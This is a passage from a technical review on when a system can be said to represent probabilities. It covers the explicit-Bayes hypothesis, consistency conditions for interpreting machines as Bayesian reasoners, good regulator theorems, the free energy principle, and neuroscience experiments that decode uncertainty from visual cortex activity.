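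### Allowing only the optimal model

Requiring the optimal model would end these adjustments. Under this proposal, a system represents probabilities only if it behaves like the ideal observer, whose prior and likelihood come from the task. In the task with the bars, the switching point must be 11 cm, which an experimenter can predict before testing anyone.

But inference from wrong assumptions is still inference, as the example of the pedestrian on a country road showed. Lippl and colleagues add that statisticians routinely analyse data with models they know to be wrong, and nobody says they have stopped using probability. The requirement also classifies people oddly. They would count as representing probabilities when they combine information from two senses, because they weight each source by its reliability almost optimally, but not when they detect faint signals or report their confidence,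 because they often depart from the optimum in those tasks. Requiring people only to come close to the optimal model would not help, because their assumptions may not be even roughly right.

Outside the laboratory, the optimal model is often unclear. An experimenter can decide how long the bars are and how bad each mistake is, but no one has fixed the range of situations in which a pedestrian judges the speed of cars, or exactly how bad it is to arrive late. Different utility functions can lead to very different "optimal" behaviour, as in the goalkeeper example.

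Optimal behaviour is also possible without representing probabilities. A learner could sort bars by comparing them with a remembered length. After wrongly answering "A", the learner shortens the remembered length slightly, and after wrongly answering "B", lengthens it by the same amount. These changes balance out when both mistakes are equally common, which happens at 11 cm. The learner ends up very close to the ideal observer without ever representing a prior, a likelihood or a posterior. Lippl and colleagues make the same point about neural networks, since any sufficiently flexible network can learn to produce optimal outputs.

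Another proposal is to require evidence of a complicated distribution, for example one with several peaks, because a best guess with a measure of uncertainty attached can imitate a Gaussian. Evidence of two peaks would rule out that alternative. But Lippl and colleagues object that probability theory applies to simple distributions as much as to complicated ones, and that it has no standard measure of how complicated a distribution is. Transforming a Gaussian can produce any continuous distribution over a single variable. For instance, taking the cube root of every value drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a distribution with two peaks, near −0.93 and 0.93. A brain that stored the Gaussian and applied the cube root later would have the same information as one that stored the two-peaked distribution.

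### The explicit-Bayes hypothesis

In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), Xue and Rahnev try to restrict the algorithm instead of the assumptions. They hypothesize that cognitive algorithms explicitly apply Bayes' rule, even if the prior is false, the rewards are mistaken or the noise is misjudged. To test this for a given task, researchers should compare a set of models and see whether the best one explicitly applies the rule. If it does, this supports the hypothesis for that task, and if it doesn't, this counts against it.

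The hypothesis is deliberately narrow. It excludes simple heuristics, such as relying only on the most informative cue. It also excludes some models that their designers regard as Bayesian, including certain models based on sampling, *amortized inference* (in which a system learns to go directly from inputs to conclusions instead of calculating each one afresh) and *predictive coding* (in which a system adjusts its estimates to reduce its prediction errors). Xue and Rahnev accept that such models may still be Bayesian at the computational level. Representing uncertainty is not enough to qualify either, because they think too many models can be said to do so.

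Their treatment of heuristics relies on work by Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), the last two of whom had started the debate in 2011. It interprets heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors. Suppose someone uses two cues to predict which of two football teams will win, and must learn how much more weight one cue deserves than the other. If the person's prior for this difference is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of τ², and the difference estimated from the data is d with a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean is d × τ² / (1 + τ²). This is half of d when τ² = 1, and about a hundredth of d when τ² = 0.01. As τ² approaches zero, the person gives both cues the same weight whatever the data, which is the heuristic of simply counting the cues in favour of each team. The heuristic is therefore a limiting case of Bayesian inference at the computational level, although it only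 involves counting at the algorithmic level.

Xue and Rahnev recognize that Bayesian and non-Bayesian models can make the same predictions, so they recommend simple tasks with many conditions. In their proposed experiment, people judge whether a small striped patch tilts left or right. The experiment combines four priors for the direction of tilt, four reward structures and four levels of contrast, for a total of 64 conditions. Xue and Rahnev expect that only a few models will be plausible for such a simple task, and that 64 conditions will be enough to tell them apart.

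To see what the experiment could establish, suppose that the patch tilts by one degree to either side and that people perceive the tilt as x, with Gaussian noise of variance σ². (Positive values of x are tilts to the right.) A Bayesian observer answers "right" when

2x / σ² + log prior odds + log reward ratio > 0

where the odds and the ratio are those of right to left. If the rewards are equal and right is three times as probable as left, the observer should answer "right" for any x above −0.55 when σ² is 1, and above −2.2 when σ² is 4. A few numbers therefore determine the switching point in all 64 conditions. An observer who shifted the switching point by the same amount at every contrast would behave differently, and the experiment could detect this.

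But we can multiply the inequality by σ² / 2 and move some terms to the other side:

x > −(σ² / 2) × (log prior odds + log reward ratio)

This rule describes someone who compares the perceived tilt with a threshold and leans further towards the favoured answer when the patch is hard to see. One could write it with a "bias" in place of the two logarithms, without mentioning likelihoods or posteriors. Xue and Rahnev say that when two models produce identical outputs, the hypothesis remains undecided until researchers collect data that distinguish them. No further data on the observer's choices could distinguish these two versions, because they are the same inequality. The 64 conditions are useful for testing whether priors, rewards and noise combine as Bayes' rule requires, but they cannot show whether the observer applies Bayes' rule explicitly.

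Xue and Rahnev consider judgements of confidence especially promising, because people who report their confidence are often being asked for a probability. The *Bayesian confidence hypothesis* holds that people base these reports on posterior probabilities. The main alternative is that they report how strong the sensory evidence seems, without applying Bayes' rule. In the task with the bars, strength could be the distance between the perceived length and 11 cm. Suppose someone perceives a bar as 12 cm long. In good light, a Bayesian observer is 88% confident that it is a B-bar. In poor light, where perception adds noise with a variance of 3, that confidence should fall to 62%. Someone who goes by strength alone is equally confident in both cases, because the distance is still 1 cm.

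Xue and Rahnev cite three comparisons, from 2022, 2024 and 2025, that favoured non-Bayesian models of confidence. They call these findings preliminary, and two of the three come from their own research group. Such results are also hard to interpret, because someone who applies Bayes' rule but wrongly believes that the light makes no difference will report 88% in both cases, just like the person who goes by strength. Since the Bayesian hypothesis allows for mistaken beliefs about noise, equal confidence in good and poor light does not refute it. Researchers therefore have to exclude this observer from the models they compare, and the result then depends on which mistakes they consider plausible.

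Reports of confidence may also depart from the posterior after it has been calculated. With three categories, someone might calculate posterior probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% for one stimulus, and 50%, 25% and 25% for another. They may feel more confident about the second because the gap between the two most probable categories is larger. Their confidence then doesn't equal the probability of being right, which violates the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, even though they used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities.

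Whether using Bayes' rule explicitly is a difference in mechanism depends on what "explicit" requires of the physical system. If it requires only that the best-fitting equation contain a prior multiplied by a likelihood, rearranging the equation can change the verdict without any change in the brain. The difference would be real if the brain held the prior and the likelihood in separate states that experimenters could alter one at a time. The pedestrian who remembers ten cars has something like these separate states, because new memories would change the prior and clearer air would change how strongly each memory responds. On Xue and Rahnev's criterion, a model of this pedestrian might well count as non-Bayesian, even though the activity of the memories corresponds to the exact posterior. A brain could therefore fail the explicit-Bayes test and still represent probabilities, for instance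 through a sampling code.

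## Beliefs that must update consistently over time

A pedestrian who watches a car for several seconds has to revise the same belief repeatedly, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next glimpse. An investigator who describes the pedestrian's internal states as beliefs therefore needs a description that holds over the whole sequence. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, turned this requirement into a precise condition. The condition depends only on which internal states can follow which, so unlike the explicit-Bayes hypothesis, it doesn't depend on how anyone writes the system's equations.

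### Reading states as beliefs

Virgo and colleagues define a *machine* as anything with a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs and a rule, possibly random, for how each input changes the state. To describe a machine as reasoning about a hidden variable h, an investigator must add an *interpretation map* and a *model*. The interpretation map assigns to each state y a probability distribution q(h | y), which the investigator reads as the machine's belief when it is in that state. The model gives the probability p(s | h) of each input s for each value of h. The prior is the belief assigned to the starting state.

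The interpretation is *consistent* if, whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

q(h | y′) × p(s | y) = q(h | y) × p(s | h)

Here p(s | y) is the probability of s according to the belief held in state y, which is the sum of q(h | y) × p(s | h) over all values of h. Dividing each term by this sum gives Bayes' rule. The prior is the belief that the map assigns to the old state, and the posterior is the belief that the same map must assign to the new state. The model must also stay the same from one step to the next. The machine doesn't need to calculate any of these probabilities, as long as each input moves it to a state that the map labels with the correct posterior.

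This version suits a hidden variable that never changes, such as the bias of a coin. A more general version allows h to change between observations. The model then gives the joint probability of the next input and the next value of h, and the new state must represent the correct posterior over that value. Statisticians call this *Bayesian filtering*.

Engineers build machines that meet the general condition. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) gives the example of the Kalman filter, whose state consists of the parameters of a Gaussian distribution. Suppose a filter that tracks a car's speed is in the state (30, 3), which stands for a mean of 30 and a variance of 3. Its model assumes that the speed drifts between measurements, which adds 1 to the variance, and that measurements have a noise variance of 4. When a measurement of 38 arrives, the drift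 has raised the filter's variance to 4, the same as the noise variance, so the filter weights the old mean and the measurement equally and moves to the state (34, 2). An engineer chooses the model first and then builds the machine, whereas Virgo and colleagues start with the machine and ask whether any map and model fit it.

The consistency condition doesn't require a machine's beliefs to match its surroundings. A pedestrian who crosses a country road with a prior learned from slow town traffic can still meet the condition, because beliefs can be consistent and wrong.

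### Machines that have only trivial interpretations

Every machine has a consistent interpretation in which all its states stand for the same belief and the inputs carry no information about h. For many machines, this is the only consistent interpretation.

Suppose a machine has finitely many states and is so noisy that any input may move it from any state to any other. In any state, its belief must give at least one input nonzero probability. That belief and input determine a single posterior. Since the machine may then land in any state, every state must represent that posterior.

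The size of the transition probabilities makes no difference as long as they are above zero. A digital thermometer that jumped to a random reading once in a billion steps would still be an excellent thermometer, but it would have only trivial interpretations. This seriously limits the condition's use for neurons, which are noisy. The condition Virgo and colleagues state is for exact inference. They expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, which would presumably tolerate small errors.

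### A counter with many meanings

One of their examples is a machine that watches a coin and stores only the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. Suppose the coin is either coin A, which lands heads with probability p, or coin B, which lands heads with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.75, each head multiplies the odds in favour of coin A by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. If the odds are even at a count of zero, a count of 2 stands for odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the coin is A. If p is 0.6, each head multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the same count stands for a probability of 69%.

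| Count | Probability of coin A if p = 0.75 | Probability of coin A if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 96% | 77% |

Both readings are consistent, and so is the reading for any other p. We can also choose which belief a count of zero stands for. If it stands for odds of 9 to 1 against coin A, and p is 0.75, a count of 2 stands for even odds. We can't determine which of these beliefs a count stands for by observing how the counter works.

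The condition still excludes some interpretations. A head followed by a tail returns the counter to its previous state, so the pair must leave the belief unchanged. A coin that lands heads with probability b produces this pair with probability b(1 − b). The belief therefore stays the same only if every coin to which it assigns positive probability has the same value of b(1 − b), which limits the possibilities to two coins with biases p and 1 − p. So we can't interpret the counter as estimating a bias that might lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

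A machine that counts heads and tails separately does allow that interpretation. If all biases are equally probable at the start, the expected probability of heads is 75% after two heads, and 67% after three heads and a tail. The first counter shows 2 in both cases, so it cannot represent the difference between these beliefs. The machine with two counts is in a different state in each case. It also allows every interpretation of the first counter, because subtracting tails from heads gives that counter's value. Its state after two heads can therefore be interpreted as a 75% expected probability of heads, or as a 90% probability that the coin is coin A.

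### A switch and a hidden lamp

A wall switch is either up or down. At each step, someone either flips it or leaves it alone. Could its position represent a belief about some fixed fact, such as whether the owner of the house is away this week?

If a press is L times as probable when the owner is away as when they are not, each press multiplies the odds that the owner is away by L. Two presses return the switch to its original position, so they must leave the odds unchanged, which means L² = 1. Since L can't be negative, it must be 1, so a press is no evidence either way, and the up and down positions stand for the same belief.

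We can avoid this argument by choosing a model in which nobody ever presses the switch. If the machine receives an input to which its current belief gives zero probability, Bayes' rule doesn't specify a posterior, so the condition allows any new belief. Up could then stand for a 90% probability that the owner is away and down for 20%, with the belief changing only when someone presses the switch, which the model treats as impossible. Virgo and colleagues chose this permissive rule as the minimal assumption, and they mention stricter alternatives, such as requiring models in which no input is impossible. A stricter rule seems better for testing whether a system is reasoning.

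The switch is easier to interpret if the hidden variable can change. Suppose that each press turns a lamp in another room on or off. Let up mean a 90% probability that the lamp is on, and down a 10% probability. If the probability was 90% before a press, it is 10% afterwards, which is what the new position means. The interpretation is therefore consistent, and it would be equally consistent with 60% and 40%, or with 100% and 0%.

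On this reading, the switch's belief changes with the lamp but never becomes more or less certain, because a press changes the lamp without giving any evidence of whether it was on. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in control theory. According to the internal model principle, under certain assumptions, a controller can counteract disturbances from its environment only if it contains a model of whatever causes them, meaning a simplified copy that changes in step with the original. The paper proves that such a copy can always be interpreted as performing Bayesian filtering, but of a degenerate kind in which the posterior doesn't depend on the observation.

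### How much freedom remains

The lamp example generalizes to any machine without randomness. We can posit a hidden duplicate of the machine that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, and interpret each state of the machine as certainty that the duplicate is in that state too. These beliefs update correctly whatever the machine does.

The recipe can also assign arbitrary probabilities to the states. Suppose we want counts of 0, 1 and 2 to stand for probabilities of 50%, 75% and 80% that some variable z equals 1. No pair of coins can produce these figures, because the first head would have to multiply the odds by 3 and the second by only 4/3. But we can add z to the hidden world and let it take a fresh value at every step, with a probability that depends on the duplicate's count. If z equals 1 with probability 80% whenever the duplicate is at 2, then 80% is the correct belief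 for a machine at 2.

This extends over time the earlier construction, which built a generative model from a system's own rule. Lippl and colleagues were therefore right about deterministic machines, even if one fixed model must cover a whole run. Requiring consistency rules out interpretations only if the model is also limited. If h must stay the same and the inputs may depend only on h, a single likelihood has to account for every step of every possible sequence, and it can be tested on a machine that returns to an earlier state. A table of inputs and outputs allows no such test, because each input has its own row.

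Noisy machines are a partial exception. A machine that can jump from any state to any other has only trivial interpretations, even when the hidden variable may change. But if an investigator counts the sources of noise as inputs, the machine is deterministic, and they can give it a hidden duplicate.

### Actions and goals

A system's actions might help narrow down its beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the framework to machines that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which an agent must choose actions that bring as much reward as possible over time, without seeing the state of the world directly. A machine counts as solving a POMDP if its beliefs update consistently and its action in each of its internal states is the best one given the belief for that state.

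Suppose the counter is attached to a device that bets on coin A whenever the count is 2 or more. If a winning bet gains 1 and a losing bet loses 4, betting is worthwhile when the probability of coin A is above 80%. The reading with p = 0.75 fits, because the probability rises from 75% to 90% between counts of 1 and 2. The reading with p = 0.6 does not, because under it the device should wait for a count of 4. But Biehl and Virgo treat the rewards as part of the interpretation, so the machine need not actually receive them. If the assumed loss is only 2, betting is worthwhile above 67%. The reading with p = 0.6 then fits, and the one with p = 0.75 does not, because under it the device should already bet at a count of 1. A change in the assumed beliefs can therefore be offset by a change in the assumed rewards, much as priors and losses can offset each other in models of perception.

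McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe behaviour as an attempt to maximize the probability of achieving some goal at least once. The investigator may choose both the goal and the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. They show that, with this freedom, every system has at least one such description. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is a goal and an environment for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof supposes that the system believes it will have no chance of success if it ever departs from its actual behaviour. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents from their behaviour alone, and they doubt that such an explanation would often be useful.

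They also found that a goal can distort the beliefs we attribute to an agent. Imagine an agent whose first move has a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, the agent enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the agent enters room Y, where action B would bring a first. The agent can't tell the rooms apart. Since it needs only one success, it should always choose B, as though it were certain of being in room Y. An onlooker who knew the odds but not the goal might conclude that the agent updates its beliefs badly. The beliefs in this framework follow Bayes' rule if they are also conditional on the agent not having succeeded yet. Even with that condition, the beliefs attributed to a system with limited memory may not follow the rule.

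### Does every good regulator have a model?

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their proof covered only regulators that are no more complex than necessary, and researchers have since built many simple artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version, which applies to every good regulator but is about how an observer can interpret the regulator.

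In this setup, an agent and an environment affect each other in discrete, deterministic steps. An observer chooses a *good set* of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the combined system never leaves that part once inside it. The agent does not have to succeed from every starting point.

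For example, suppose a room warms by one degree at each step if a thermostat's heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then registers "cold" below 21 degrees, which turns the heater on for the next step, or "warm" otherwise, which turns it off. The good set is any temperature from 19 to 22. If the heater is on at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, or off at 20, 21 or 22, the temperature stays in this range forever, so these six combinations form a closed set.

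The belief for each thermostat state is the set of all temperatures paired with that state in the closed set. "On" stands for the belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is at 20, 21 or 22.

| Heater | Temperatures considered possible | Possible after one step if the sensor registers "cold" | Possible after one step if it registers "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|
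| On | 19, 20, 21 | 20 | 21, 22 |
| Off | 20, 21, 22 | 19, 20 | 21 |

A "cold" signal turns the heater on, and the temperatures in the "cold" column all belong to the belief for "on", just as those in the "warm" column all belong to the belief for "off". The beliefs are therefore consistent in Virgo and colleagues' sense, which allows an agent to forget information but never to rule out a possibility without grounds. They proved that beliefs obtained this way are consistent exactly when the set is closed. The agent can also be interpreted as believing that its goal is currently satisfied, because the closed set lies inside the good set. Being a good regulator is thus equivalent to having such an interpretation.

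These beliefs are *possibilistic*, meaning that they specify which temperatures are possible but not how probable each one is. Regulation, as defined here, depends only on whether the system stays within the good set, so the closed set provides no weights for building a probability distribution. Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend the result to systems with randomness. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to think that even a perfect thermostat represents probabilities.

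The beliefs attributed to the thermostat also depend on the observer's choices. The observer could choose a smaller closed set containing only "on at 20" and "off at 21", between which the system alternates. With this set, the belief attributed to the same thermostat always identifies the exact temperature.

The model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state and succeeds as a regulator by staying where it is. By the theorem, it has a belief about its environment, but this belief never changes because the doorstop has no other state. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who eliminates suspects one by one and whose internal states must change with the evidence. They expect most organisms and robots to fall somewhere between the two. For this reason, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice to begin designing a regulator by building a model.

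The good set can also concern the agent itself. An animal that keeps its temperature within a safe range is a good regulator, so under the theorem it has beliefs about its surroundings.

### Whose beliefs are they?

Virgo and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating something as having beliefs and desires is a stance an observer can take towards it. In their view, the observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the goal is, and which interpretation map to use. But the observer can't choose freely, because the dynamics determine which maps are consistent. It is a fact about the counter that it can be read as comparing two coins but not as estimating an arbitrary bias. Nothing about the counter determines whether p is 0.75 or 0.6, although its designer's intentions might.

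This position is coherent but leaves out an important test. For Dennett, taking the stance is worthwhile when it predicts a system's behaviour better than a physical description does. Biehl and Virgo replace this test with a consistency requirement, which assumes that the investigator already knows the physical dynamics. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank the descriptions it permits, so it can't explain why attributing beliefs to a detective is so much more useful than attributing them to a doorstop.

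The *free energy principle*, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, leaves the observer fewer choices. It divides a system into internal states, external states and a *Markov blanket*, the states through which the other two interact. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston argues that the blanket allows us to treat internal states as representing external ones. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Pairing the two assigns that internal state a belief about the external states.

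A stone lying in the open is a simple example, with its surface as the blanket. Suppose that when the surface is at 15 degrees, the interior is most likely to be at 14 and the air averages 17. An interior temperature of 14 then stands for a distribution over air temperatures with a mean of 17. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, who are proponents of the theory, accept in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) that the principle covers stones as well as people. They describe such systems as flowing towards a minimum of *variational free energy*, an upper limit on surprise that is easier to compute than surprise itself. Systems that do this "look as if" they are estimating posteriors. Every system of the right kind does it, so the principle can't separate real cognition from physics that merely resembles it.

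This approach derives beliefs from the actual statistics of the system and its environment. McGregor and colleagues note that it therefore tends to assign each system a single, privileged belief, whereas the consistency requirement usually permits many. This removes some of the freedom that makes Bayesian descriptions easy to find. But according to Biehl and Virgo, the model in the original version of the theory can't differ from the real environment. If so, the theory can't describe a pedestrian whose prior comes from another town. It also assumes, among other things, that the system and its environment have settled into a stable statistical pattern. Virgo and colleagues found the components of an interpretation map in this literature, but in 2021 they did not know whether the resulting beliefs satisfied any consistency condition.

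The mathematics also works in the other direction. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) points out that one can swap the labels and describe the external states as tracking the internal ones. The air around the stone then has beliefs about the stone's interior. If we hesitate to accept this, we should also hesitate to conclude from the same equations that the stone has beliefs about the air.

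Critics object that such descriptions don't predict anything new. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which connects the free energy principle with a theory of consciousness, reports this complaint about *active inference*, the theory of perception and action based on the principle. Some researchers think that its predictions differ too little from those of other theories to be falsifiable. Friston replies that the principle is a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. Active inference itself makes claims about processes, and researchers have recently tried to distinguish it from its rivals in experiments. Ramstead and colleagues similarly describe the principle as a formal structure without empirical content of its own, like the principle of stationary action in physics. Scientists can test specific models built with it by comparing how strongly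 the data support each one.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts the critics' main point about the principle. The objection is weaker against a particular interpretation fixed in advance. An investigator who claims that a machine is estimating a coin's bias, starting with all biases equally probable, must also claim that its internal state after two heads differs from its state after three heads and a tail. Finding the same state in both cases would refute the claim, but finding different states would not rule out the other interpretations the machine allows.

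## Telling uncertainty apart from its causes

Suppose we find neurons that become more active whenever a pedestrian is less certain about a car's speed. They might represent the pedestrian's uncertainty, or only the fog that causes it. Lippl and colleagues call this problem *representational indeterminacy*. It arises even if everyone agrees on the prior and the likelihood, because these specify the pedestrian's generative model but not what the neurons represent.

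An experimenter can test whether a neuron represents the orientation of a bar by turning the bar and seeing how the neuron responds. Experimenters can't control uncertainty directly in this way because, as Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, it is a property of an observer's beliefs, not of the world. They therefore rely on a substitute, such as the contrast of an image or the confidence that people report, but a signal that follows the substitute does not necessarily represent uncertainty.

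### Decoding a posterior from contrast

Many experiments use a *grating*, a patch of parallel stripes whose orientation the subject has to judge. Low contrast makes this harder. A brain area might have two groups of cells, one encoding the estimated orientation and the other the estimated contrast. Suppose they encode 30° and 10% on one trial. An experimenter who knows that people's judgements at 10% contrast have a standard deviation of 4° can decode this activity as a Gaussian posterior with a mean of 30° and a standard deviation of 4°. If the cells encode 30° and 1%, the experimenter might decode a standard deviation of 12°. The decoded posterior may be accurate, but as with the roadside sign, the uncertainty comes from the decoder, because the cells encode only orientation and contrast.

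Experiments that vary only contrast can't exclude this possibility. In *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity*, people judged gratings at contrasts of 1%, 5% and 10% while a scanner recorded activity in their early visual cortex. The posteriors decoded from this activity were wider at lower contrasts, and their width predicted people's behaviour. Cells that encoded only orientation and contrast could produce both results if a later area had learned to rely less on faint gratings.

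Even if the brain makes the same adjustment whether it represents uncertainty or contrast, the difference matters when uncertainty has several causes. If rain and darkness each come in five degrees, a pedestrian who represents them separately has to learn how to respond to 25 combinations for every new task, while one who converts them into a single measure of uncertainty about speed only has to learn how to respond to that measure.

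### Equal uncertainty from different causes

A representation has *source invariance* if it encodes the amount of uncertainty in the same way regardless of the cause. Lippl and colleagues, who credit earlier writers with the idea, propose testing for it by finding different combinations of causes that produce equal uncertainty. For gratings, an experimenter could vary the contrast, the darkness of the room, and the random noise in the image.

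The following example has four gratings. Lowering the contrast or adding noise increases the variance of the subject's estimate by 12 square degrees. The last three columns give the firing rates of three imaginary neurons, in spikes per second.

| Grating | Contrast | Added noise | Variance | Uncertainty neuron | Low-contrast neuron | Noise neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | no | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
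| B | low | no | 16 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| C | high | yes | 16 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| D | low | yes | 28 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Gratings B and C are equally uncertain for different reasons. We can compare a population's responses to two gratings by adding up the differences in firing rate across its neurons, as the next table does for four populations. The mixture contains an uncertainty neuron and a low-contrast neuron, and the last population contains a low-contrast neuron and a noise neuron.

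| Pair | Uncertainty only | Contrast only | Mixture of uncertainty and contrast | Contrast and noise separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A and D | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B and C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B and D | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C and D | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The uncertainty code and the code with separate neurons for contrast and noise produce the same differences for every pair except B and C. An experiment without such a matched pair could not tell the two codes apart.

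Decoding uncertainty correctly from all four gratings wouldn't be enough either. In the population with separate neurons, the two firing rates add up to 20 for A, 30 for B and C, and 40 for D, so a linear decoder can recover the variance exactly. Lippl and colleagues therefore suggest *cross-decoding*, which means training a decoder on one source of uncertainty and testing it on another.

Suppose we train the decoder on A and B, which differ only in contrast, and then test it on C. With the uncertainty neuron, it correctly gives a variance of 16. With the low-contrast neuron it gives 4, because that neuron responds to C as it does to A. It also gives 4 with the separate neurons, since the noise neuron's rate never changed during training and the decoder had no reason to use it. With the mixture, a decoder that weights both neurons equally gives 10. This intermediate result is why Lippl and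 colleagues treat source invariance as a matter of degree. A representation can contain a little information about the source and still be useful to later areas that need to know the uncertainty. (A stricter condition, minimality, would allow no information about the input beyond what the posterior requires.)

Gratings that match in uncertainty may be hard to find in a real experiment. One could adjust the noise until people make equally large errors with B and C. But someone who underestimates how much the noise affects them will be more confident about C than about B, despite making equal errors. Neurons that faithfully represented this person's uncertainty would respond differently to the two gratings and seem to fail the test. Matching people's confidence as well as their errors would help to avoid this.

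The number and variety of sources also matter. If darkness and fog both make the image on the retina fainter, a signal that responds equally to them might represent faintness rather than uncertainty. Lippl and colleagues set no minimum number of sources, but consider the evidence stronger when the sources seem to have nothing in common besides causing uncertainty.

They also require *feature specificity*, meaning that the signal must encode uncertainty about a particular feature. Uncertainty about a car's speed should be readable separately from uncertainty about its distance. Otherwise the signal might reflect a general effect of being unsure, such as increased alertness. To test a supposed signal of uncertainty about orientation, an experimenter could make the grating's colour harder to judge and check whether the signal stays the same.

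### Holding the stimulus fixed

Two of the best-known experiments on neural uncertainty instead examined how uncertainty varies when the stimulus stays the same, since neural activity fluctuates even when the same image appears repeatedly.

In the first, van Bergen and colleagues (2015) showed people gratings and measured visual cortex activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Their decoder started from a model of how each voxel responds to each orientation and how its responses vary. Inverting this model with Bayes' rule gave a probability distribution over orientations for each trial, and they used its width as the measure of uncertainty. According to Walker and colleagues, this width was related to how close the grating was to vertical or horizontal, where people judge orientation best,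 and to how variable people's reports were. In later experiments, the group behind the 2015 study found that the width also predicted people's own reports of uncertainty and how strongly previous trials affected their judgements.

*Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* reports a similar experiment, in which decoded uncertainty predicted the variability of people's judgements even after controlling for differences between stimuli. The data were 157 times as probable if this relationship existed as if it did not.

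The link with behaviour is essential to such results. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* decoded numbers from activity in the parietal cortex. The decoder's errors tended to be larger when its posteriors were wider, with a correlation of 0.33 in one set of scans. This is a useful check on the decoder, but it doesn't show that the brain has access to the same measure of uncertainty.

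In the second well-known experiment, published in 2020, Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of monkeys. The monkeys sorted gratings into two categories with the same average orientation, one narrow and one wide. The best answer in this task depends on uncertainty. Suppose the orientations in the two categories have standard deviations of 3° and 15°. If perception adds noise with a standard deviation of 2°, an ideal observer should answer "wide" whenever the perceived orientation is more than 6.3° from the average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10°, the cutoff is 13.4°. An orientation perceived as 10° from the average should therefore be called "wide" in the first case and "narrow" in the second.

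The researchers used an artificial neural network to decode a likelihood function from the neurons' activity on each trial. The uncertainty in this likelihood helped to explain the monkeys' choices even among trials with the same contrast, where contrast could not have caused the differences in behaviour.

But the monkey's *estimate* of the contrast varied. Lippl and colleagues, who credit the objection to Morrison (2023), point out that the same fluctuations in neural activity could affect this estimate. A grating shown at 10% contrast might produce an internal estimate of 7% on one trial and 13% on the next. A decoder would find more uncertainty on the first trial, and the monkey would behave as if it were less certain, even if the visual cortex encoded only orientation and contrast, because a later area could compute the uncertainty from the estimated contrast. The experiment therefore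 doesn't show whether the primary visual cortex represents uncertainty or supplies the information from which another area computes it.

The experiment on motion direction partly answers the objection. Its control analyses showed that the average strength of the fMRI signal could not explain the relationship between decoded uncertainty and behaviour. Higher contrast usually produces a stronger response in the visual cortex, so we might expect fluctuations in estimated contrast to change this average. However, the contrast estimate could depend on the pattern of activity across voxels rather than its average strength. Walker and colleagues also acknowledge that attention could affect both neural activity and behaviour while the stimulus stays fixed. An experimenter could address the original objection more directly by asking subjects to judge contrast as well as orientation, and checking whether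 decoded uncertainty predicts anything beyond the judged contrast.

### Varying contrast and spread

In *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (2020), Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues tested source invariance with two causes of uncertainty. They analysed recordings from 78 neurons in the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, of anaesthetised macaques. Each stimulus was a mixture of moving gratings at either 100% or 33% contrast, and the gratings' orientations had one of five amounts of spread around a central orientation. Lower contrast and wider spread both make the central orientation harder to judge.

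Hénaff and colleagues proposed that a neuron's average response encodes the orientation, while variability in its *gain* encodes the uncertainty. The gain is a factor that multiplies the neuron's firing rate and differs from one presentation to the next. If the average number of spikes is m and the gain has a standard deviation of g, then

variance of the spike count = m + g²m²

The first term is the variability that a neuron would have with a constant gain. For one neuron, g was 0.10 at high contrast and 0.25 at low contrast. With an average of 20 spikes, these values give variances of 24 and 45.

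The researchers measured uncertainty by calculating how much information each neuron's responses contained about orientation. When contrast fell, the Fisher information for one neuron dropped from 7.03 to 2.46, which nearly triples the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of orientation could have. Across the ten combinations of contrast and spread, the correlation between average gain variability and average uncertainty was 0.80. The correlation was weaker for individual neurons, with a median of 0.49.

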